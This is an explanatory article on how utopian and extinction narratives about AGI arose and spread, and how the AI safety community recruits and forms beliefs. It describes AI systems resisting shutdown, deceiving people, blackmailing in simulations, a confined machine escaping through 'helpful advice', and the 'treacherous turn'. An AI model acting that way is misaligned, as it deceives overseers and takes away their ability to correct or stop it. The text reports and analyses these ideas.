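# Utopian and Extinction Narratives about Artificial General Intelligence: How They Spread and What They Change

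## The two narratives and how sociologists study them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work a person can do. The leading AI companies say they want to build it, and two stories about what happens next have become common among the people who build, fund, regulate and write about AI. In the utopian narrative, AGI ends disease, scarcity and perhaps death. In the extinction narrative, AGI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Sociologists can study each story as they would any other widely held belief, by asking who holds it, where those people got it and what they do because of it. They can do this without first deciding whether the story is true.

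There is no agreed definition of AGI. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a running record of industry predictions, notes that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "not a super-useful term" in 2025. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's future, so the term covers some outcomes that people survive. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of research on such risks from AI, also includes any harm morally comparable to extinction.

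P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The numbers run from zero to above 90%, and they rarely measure the same thing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. *The Problem*, by MIRI's research leaders, gives a figure "upward of 90%", but only for a world where governments make no aggressive response soon. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has given 10% within 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50% with no deadline. By November 2026, the news site Common Dreams was giving his estimate as 10–20% in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A p(doom) indicates roughly where someone stands, but it is close to useless as a measurement unless the speaker adds the deadline, the conditions and the meaning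 of "doom".

### What the believers say

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presents the utopian narrative in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth is the source of everything good, that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that AI is about to multiply that growth. Once intelligence and energy reinforce each other, he expects prices to fall until physical goods cost as little as pencils, people and machines to find cures that are unimaginable today, and a population of 50 billion or more to spread to other planets. He also argues that every delay kills people whom AI would have saved, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

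Andreessen denies being a utopian, though he does so under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". David Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

The extinction narrative starts from the same machines. Nothing makes AI progress stop at the human level, and an AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles. Developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot choose that goal precisely. The first superintelligence will therefore probably pursue something its makers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if people switch the system off or change its aims, so humans become an obstacle. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive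 the first serious failure of a superintelligence to learn from it. MIRI concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

The two stories share four premises.

- AGI is possible. MIRI sees no ceiling at the human level, and Andreessen expects capabilities to rise to "unimagined heights".
- It is near. MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Andreessen believes that an "intelligence takeoff" is at hand.
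- It changes everything, from medicine and wages to the number of humans alive.
- A few builders decide the outcome. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and, as Common Dreams reported, that a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave its default path.

The last premise fits Andreessen least well, since he credits markets and distrusts anyone who claims to steer them, although he still treats builders as heroes.

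The two narratives differ on whether humans would stay in control. Andreessen writes that humans will always be "the masters of technology", but does not explain how they would control a system more intelligent than they are. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who used to carry the accelerationist label "e/acc" on his profile, does offer an explanation. In a 2026 debate that the AI-risk campaigner Liron Shapira published as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan said that he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and that it may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet he put p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". He argued that no single system can take over, because many AIs will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He also gave a 5% chance that humans will have replaced every biological body with silicon by then, an outcome that others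 might well count as doom.

People who accept the shared premises can see opposite things in the same event. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's announcement, which calls the proof "one dawn across science of something far greater". He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, not yet weapons-grade but from a production line that may get there.

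### Those who reject one story or both

In *The Stories We Govern By*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three camps on four dimensions, using one manifesto-like text from each. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* for the extinction narrative and Andreessen's manifesto for the accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible and regard most restraint as harmful. For the present-harm critics, who put bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power ahead of extinction, they chose the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after Google forced her out.

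| Dimension | Extinction narrative | Accelerationists | Present-harm critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Survival first, since every other good depends on it | Abundance and expansion without limit | Technology that serves marginalised communities, with the option of not building it |
| Social order and values | Safety; reckless developers endanger everyone | Ambition, merit and free markets; entrepreneurs lead and regulators obstruct | Care, shared authorship and redistribution; affected communities lead |
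| Role of science and technology | A source of great progress, until AI takes research out of human hands | The one lasting engine of growth, and the remedy for its own side effects | Never neutral; its worth depends on who controls it and for whom |
| Determinism or agency | Disaster, unless governments jointly halt development | Prosperity, as long as nobody interferes with markets | Deeper inequality, unless communities organise against it |

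Accelerationists keep the utopian narrative and reject the extinction one, while present-harm critics reject both. In a 2023 anniversary letter, DAIR asked for attention to "real harms of AI" and put "existential risks" in scare quotes, next to the word "imagined". The letter describes research on wage theft at Amazon, work with African content moderators who had formed a union, and a paper written with artists about what image generators do to their livelihoods. Andreessen does not distinguish these critics from MIRI. His manifesto lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for a single six-decade "demoralization campaign".

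Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are determinists because each presents the future as fixed unless the world adopts that camp's remedy. This is a stretch for DAIR, which the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, describes as rooted in the belief that AI "is not inevitable" and that its harms are preventable. The word "unless" also makes the predictions in the bottom row of the table conditional. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient unless someone treats it is not a fatalist. The comparison does support a narrower but still useful conclusion, that each text reduces the future to two outcomes and gives its own side the power to decide between them. One text per camp is also a thin sample, as the two researchers acknowledge when they call their analysis a snapshot.

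The table leaves out another position. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object that utopians and pessimists alike treat it as something close to a separate species. They call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They argue that researchers first invent a method, then companies make products from it, then people start using the products, and finally organisations, habits and laws adapt. In their view, large benefits and harms come only with use, and the whole sequence takes decades.

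Much of their evidence concerns slow or failed uptake. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Those numbers are old for this field, and programming is a harder test because AI now writes most of the code. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that the number of employed software engineers was still growing. People still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and those parts of the job have expanded to fill the time saved.

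Critics reply that speed is the wrong test. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* (2026) that if progress continues as he expects, society cannot treat AI as normal. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. They have also looked for agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The joint statement by Kapoor and colleagues (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, holds that AI works mostly as a normal tool until strong AGI emerges, if it does. The two sides still disagree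 about almost everything that would come afterwards.

### Four concepts for following a belief

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of the future, tied to a technology and backed by institutions. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff, whom Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, defined them in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The American executive order of 2025 on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" is a clear example, because it turned a view many people already held, that AI was a race the United States had to win, into government policy. Jasanoff's definition refers to desirable futures, so applying the term to extinction means stretching it to cover feared ones as well.

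The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future attract money and allies and create obligations in the present. In 2022, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, they found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and that these promises then made it hard for the governments to change course. The governments needed returns on their investments and had to be seen delivering the revolution they had announced. A promise can have this effect even if the technology never fulfils it.

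An epistemic culture is the set of practices a community uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, explains his method in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He says that writing out a future in concrete detail can show that a scenario he had dismissed makes sense at each step, or that one he had expected has plot holes he cannot fix. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this barely evidence at all and prefer the record of how earlier technologies spread. When the *AI 2027* team ask them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they decline to produce a scenario, which the team consider a defect in Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. Kokotajlo's own record partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that his 2021 predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but that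 those about its social effects mostly were not.

A performative prediction changes the likelihood of what it predicts because people act on it. In an example from Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* (2026), investors who expect a currency to fall sell it, which makes it fall. MIRI's 90% prediction is meant to prevent the outcome it describes. It applies to a world without a strong policy response, and MIRI publishes it to provoke one. Forecasts that AGI is unstoppable may instead help bring about what they predict. An opinion column, ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, argues that such forecasts turn adoption into a race and make questions about cost and accountability sound like resistance to progress, but it does not measure the effect.

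### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

All four concepts help explain why people believe something, and writers can be tempted to treat that explanation as a refutation. Andreessen traces his opponents' ideas to Communism and their mood to resentment. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* introduces the extinction scenario as a persistent trope of science fiction. The ITWeb column points to the commercial value of making AI look inevitable.

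Even if all of them are right about the origins, whether a superintelligent AI would escape human control is still an open question. The answer depends on how such systems work and what people do about them, not on who raised the question first. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. The Persuasion article also gives reasons that don't depend on where the idea came from, for instance that an AI able to design a deadly virus could help design the vaccine.

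The origins of a belief do matter for how far to trust testimony. The agreement of a thousand engineers is evidence if they reached the same view independently, but it is worth little more than one opinion if they all took the view from one book, or from an employer who profits from it. Discovering such a shared source weakens the appeal to numbers but doesn't change how good the book's argument is.

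Sincerity is weak evidence that a person is right, though it is tempting to give it more weight. Someone who gives up a salary to warn about AI, or spends a career trying to build it for the good of humanity, is probably not lying, which helps in judging their motives. But Shapira and Prakash Narayanan both seem to mean what they say, and they cannot both be right about whether doom by 2050 is possible. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, describing their own worldview, observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them.

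## Where the two narratives came from

The fear of intelligent machines seems to have occurred to many writers separately, which would make their agreement stronger evidence. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, argued in a local newspaper that people were creating their own successors. He wrote that machines were constantly improving and that humans would eventually become the inferior race, so anyone who wished the species well should destroy every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), manufactured workers called robots kill every human being but one.

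Both examples open the timeline of early ideas that lukeprog (2012) compiled in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. lukeprog is the forum handle of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI. Some of the later plots he lists are subtler than a revolt. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to protect people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a self-improving computer worm fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

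As Muehlhauser concluded, the ideas developed gradually over decades as people passed them on, so the authors were less separate than they look. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as they do in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing had also discussed intelligent machines with the statistician Irving John Good, a younger colleague at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. Good developed the old fear of machines taking control into an argument.

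### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument takes up one paragraph of an essay by Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
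4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps follow almost from the definition. The argument can fail at the fourth, because being able to improve a design does not guarantee that the improvements keep coming. If each generation of machines is 10% better than the one before, the machines are more than 100 times better than the first after 50 generations. If instead the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, because the easy improvements go first, the machines level off about 21% above where they started. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but his paragraph does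 not establish which of these patterns would hold.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000, and he wanted it soon. His essay opens by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building one early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk, James Barrat connects this to Good's life. Computers had helped to defeat Germany, and during the Cold War Good hoped that a much better one might rescue humanity again. Barrat also notes that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out the proviso about docility. An online collection of Good's sayings still ends the sentence at "need ever make", which turns his conditional argument into a promise.

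Good considered both outcomes from the start. In a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was arguing that nobody could rely on the off switch, because a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the question.

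In 1998, Good wrote a short biographical note to accompany an award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant years later. In it, Good quoted his old opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he now thought that international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and that people were lemmings.

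### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted the danger and recommended going ahead. In *Mind Children* (1988) he granted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but argued for rushing to build them because something else would kill us otherwise. He expected a deadly virus to evolve or an asteroid to hit sooner or later, and thought a larger and more capable culture would have a better chance of coping. Good's opening sentence rests on the same reasoning, which makes AI both a threat to survival and the best protection against every other threat. The conclusion depends on which danger comes first. Asteroid impacts large enough to end civilisation are very rare, so a culture could wait centuries for safer machines at little extra risk from asteroids, though engineered viruses might leave it less time.

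Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence its popular name, the singularity. He chose the word because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce such intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His evidence was mainly the steady improvement of computer hardware. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

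Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country banning it would only let someone else get it first. He also rejected the proposal by Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the captors' time, and would sooner or later offer them some "helpful advice" that led to the prisoner's escape. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would choose the more dangerous version.

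The talk goes on to present both narratives, a few pages apart. Vinge considered human extinction possible and thought it might not be the scariest outcome. In his best case, people become their own successors and live for as long as the universe can support them. He declined to choose between the two narratives because he thought the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil. He also predicted that as the singularity approached, it would loom larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace".

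The futurist Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the hardware argument to many other technologies, predicted the singularity for 2045, and dwelt on the rewards, above all the end of ageing. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, credits Vinge, Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky with a loosely shared vision. In the hopeful version, humanity turns stars into resources, and in the fearful version, AI turns humanity into resources. Farrell complains that today's debates rest on speculation that long predates the present models.

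The dates support Farrell, though the speculation was never wholly detached from the technology. IBM had asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns, and in his 1965 essay he predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Present models are vast neural networks. Good's guess about the hardware does not vindicate his fourth step, but it shows more attention to the technology than a story would have required.

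### One mailing list, two conclusions

In the 1990s, so few people took Vinge seriously that they could fit on one mailing list. It belonged to the Extropians, a largely Californian group who wanted technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Muehlhauser credits the list, which opened in 1991, with many ideas that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. Nobody can check most of the early borrowing, because subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private and the archive that later surfaced starts in 1996.

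The surviving posts show how small the circle was. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), by Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and colleagues, Vinge debates the singularity over two weeks with Finney, a programmer; Hanson, later a well-known economist; and Yudkowsky, then 19. Finney opens by asking whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

At the time, Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible. By his later account, he had reasoned that a mind far more intelligent than ours would know better than we do what is right, and would act on it. If so, building such a mind was the most useful thing anyone could do, and each day of delay meant deaths it could have prevented. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring about the singularity.

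Over the next few years he stopped believing that intelligence and goodness were linked. A system can predict exactly what people value without valuing any of it, just as a poker player can read an opponent's hopes without sharing them. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known illustration, a company tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips, even though it understands that nobody wanted this.

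Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion to decide the whole future. But if a superintelligence keeps whatever goals it starts with, somebody has to get those goals right beforehand, and rushing to build one is dangerous. At first he thought this problem could be solved, and he set out to design what he called Friendly AI. He grew more pessimistic as he worked, and the institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, now expects that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

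Goertzel started with the same hopes for AGI but kept them. As a boy in the early 1970s he bought *The Prometheus Project* (1968), in which the Columbia University physicist Gerald Feinberg predicted machines smarter than people and a cure for ageing within decades. The Singularity Institute, now best known for wanting to stop AGI, sponsored some of his early AGI work. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel still argues that AGI could cure "aging and death and scarcity" and that humanity may destroy itself without it.

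Goertzel calls the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading". That criticism is fair if people use the thesis to show that a superintelligence probably will have bad goals, since the thesis is only that it could. Pessimists also have to show that developers cannot reliably choose the goals, which MIRI tries to do with its argument about training. But Goertzel also needs more than a possibility. He would like to believe that a superintelligence converges on compassion even if it "starts off kind of nasty", but he told Shapira that he has not quite managed to convince himself. His disagreement with Shapira is largely about that premise.

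### How AGI got its name

This circle also spread the term "artificial general intelligence", though the earliest known use comes from outside it. Mark Gubrud (1997) used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a nanotechnology conference. He meant AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud warned that armies that machines could build and multiply automatically would tempt rivals to strike first, and that a new arms race would probably end in fighting unless states agreed to controls. He thought a "golden age of plenty" was possible but wrote that nobody knew how to organise one.

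Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. In about 2002, as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about machines with broad, human-level abilities. They had been using "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he disliked the alternatives more. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", already had another meaning in philosophy, and it implied that everyone else's AI was weak. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

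The term "AGI" gave a marginal group a shared label. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that researchers who talked about thinking machines during the lean years of the 1990s risked their reputations. Goertzel remembers that "people thought you were a nutcase". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

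The term "AGI" became less precise as more people used it. Goertzel had conceded that none of its three parts was quite right, since no real system is fully general and nobody has a clear definition of intelligence. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

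### Bostrom's arithmetic

Good and Vinge had said that the stakes were enormous. Bostrom, who had moved from the Extropian list to Oxford and founded the Future of Humanity Institute there, estimated how many future lives were at stake. His 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" cautiously assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living for a century. That makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10^16 future lives, not counting people on other planets or minds run on computers.

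Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. Its expected value is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability:

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

So reducing the risk by an amount too small for anyone to notice is worth 100 million lives, more than almost any charity could hope to save directly. Bostrom's less cautious estimates, which include minds running on computers, add dozens of zeros to that figure. The argument applies to every existential risk, but it gave people who feared AI a reason to put that danger ahead of poverty or disease even if they thought disaster was unlikely. It also connects the two narratives, because extinction would destroy the vast and happy future that utopians promise, and the better that future would be, the greater the loss.

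Many people feel that something has gone wrong here. The problem is usually called Pascal's mugging, and Yudkowsky himself described it in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give him, he can name a reward large enough to make paying look rational. A method that leads to handing over the wallet is a poor guide to giving away money. In practice, nobody can also measure a change of 10^-8 in the risk of extinction, and a project meant to reduce the risk might just as easily raise it by that much.

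Defenders reply that small probabilities deserve attention when the stakes are high. People sensibly wear seat belts even though the chance of a fatal crash on a one-mile drive in the United States is roughly 10^-8. More importantly, defenders deny that the risk is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which is high enough to justify precautions without counting 10^16 future lives. This is a good reply to the mugging objection, and it returns the debate from arithmetic to the evidence about the danger.

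It does, however, undercut the original calculation. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates inflate the value of reducing the risk. The 10^16 lives exist only if humanity also survives every later danger for a billion years. If each century carried Ord's one-in-six risk, people who survived this century could expect only about five more centuries. At a billion lives per century, the same 10^-8 reduction in this century's risk would then save about 50 lives instead of 100 million. To recover the larger figure, a believer has to hold that the danger is high now and will soon fall close to zero for good. Some do, often because they expect a well-behaved superintelligence to protect humanity.

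### *Superintelligence* and its famous readers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in July 2014. Little of its central argument was new. It combined Good's intelligence explosion with the orthogonality thesis and the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources and resist being switched off. Muehlhauser, who had read the ideas in draft, matched several of Bostrom's terms to old novels. He matched "perverse instantiation", in which a machine follows its instructions literally with disastrous results, to the plot of *With Folded Hands*, and the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, to the worm's behaviour in *The Adolescence of P1*. Bostrom added a philosopher's care with definitions and objections, and the book carried the imprint of Oxford University Press.

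The warning now reached people beyond mailing lists. In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That autumn he compared developing it to summoning a demon. In January 2015 Bill Gates said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking made almost the same argument as Good, telling the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. But Hawking had already signed a newspaper article in May, two months before *Superintelligence* came out, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless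 people learned to avoid the risks. The book can't have prompted that article, so it was not the only route by which the idea reached famous scientists.

Some AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The journalist Mark O'Connell spent months with Bostrom's circle in those years and did not believe them. He wrote in The Irish Times in September 2026 that he still doesn't believe them, but that their ideas are "no longer remotely fringe".

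## How research communities recruit members and form beliefs about AI risk

Since Bostrom's book appeared, AI safety has grown from a small mailing-list community into a field with its own student groups, career advisers, training programmes and employers. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe how the field works in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), and argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one community with shared ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-run future is a central moral priority.

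According to Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, where Ahmed presented the work, the study covers four sites where the community forms its beliefs: online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the method as ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed how people in these places behave. This is a good way to see how the parts fit together, but a poor way to find out what share of students take each step or what became of those who came to one meeting and never returned.

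### From the reading group to the job

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student at an American university who is curious about the ethics of AI and joins a student group that reads books such as *Superintelligence*. The student finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, decides to make a career of reducing the danger from AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The student does not notice until then that the same community increasingly shapes what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. The researchers say real people follow much the same path.

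*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by an insider, warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and come to believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Others may notice that they are confused but believe the conclusions anyway.

Newcomers learn how to argue on the forums. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning and long concerned with AI risk. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of interview portraits from the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a writer called Adrian who thinks in parables and anecdotes. Before posting on LessWrong, Adrian rewrites each piece with citations and explicit arguments, because rationalists might otherwise dismiss it. This helps readers check the argument, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that convinced the writer.

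Career advice gives people who are concerned about AI risk a plan for acting on it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, devoted its longest profile of a global problem to existential risk from AI. Hilton explained in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that the profile was for people who had spent some time on the website but otherwise knew little about effective altruism. These readers get the argument that AI is dangerous and the advice to work on the problem from the same organisation.

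The next step is a fellowship. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Fellows also find company. Another portrait in *The Seeker's Game*, headed "An Oasis of Sanity", describes a graduate who comes to Berkeley to work on AI safety and feels at home there.

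Knowing people also helps with the last step. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone familiar is "so much easier" because a stranger needs vetting. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and consulting. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. A 23-year-old who has been through the reading group and the fellowship may well find it easier, which would favour recruits who learned about AI risk from the community.

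### Forecasts, papers and prizes

Forecasters' dates and probabilities make the danger concrete enough for a student to plan a career around. Forum users also check the forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started LEAP, a panel that regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. An early report appeared to give a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) show that readers objected to the wording and FRI corrected it. Panellists had estimated that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. Because this was a forecast of a future vote, a panellist could be certain of the 23% figure and also certain that another scenario would get more votes.

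Researchers test the community's fears in experiments, which forecasters and career advisers can then cite. Anthropic's researchers, for example, have reported models that deceived people in stress tests and blackmailed them in simulations. Much of this work reaches readers before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers therefore post on preprint servers or on LessWrong, where students and future employers can read the results immediately.

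Prize competitions draw new people to questions the sponsor has chosen. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* also describes prizes for entries that a panel of superforecasters found informative. The competition brought together forum readers, forecasters and researchers, and an entrant could in principle win by showing that the fund was wrong. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead, who had announced the competition and had since resigned, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. He encouraged entrants to send their work to another funder's contest the following year.

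### What people do with a p(doom)

P(doom) brings forecasting into ordinary conversation. "I'm quite worried" is much vaguer than "10%", which invites other people to give their own figure and explain the difference. Listeners can also use the number to tell which side the speaker is on. In *Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, a doctoral student criticises the research habits of effective altruists, but first reassures readers that he or she doesn't find effective altruists cringe, thinks highly of several of their leading figures, and assigns more than 10% to AI killing everyone, a figure that signals membership of the community.

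In public, people use estimates of the probability of human extinction to sound an alarm. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His two remarks are easier to reconcile if the figure expresses how seriously to take the danger than if it is a measurement.

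Details get lost as these figures spread. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's timeframe as the next ten years. The summary at the top shortens this by more than half, to "this decade", and attributes the estimate to more than one Anthropic researcher. That week, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. Chivers (2026) reported his warning under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

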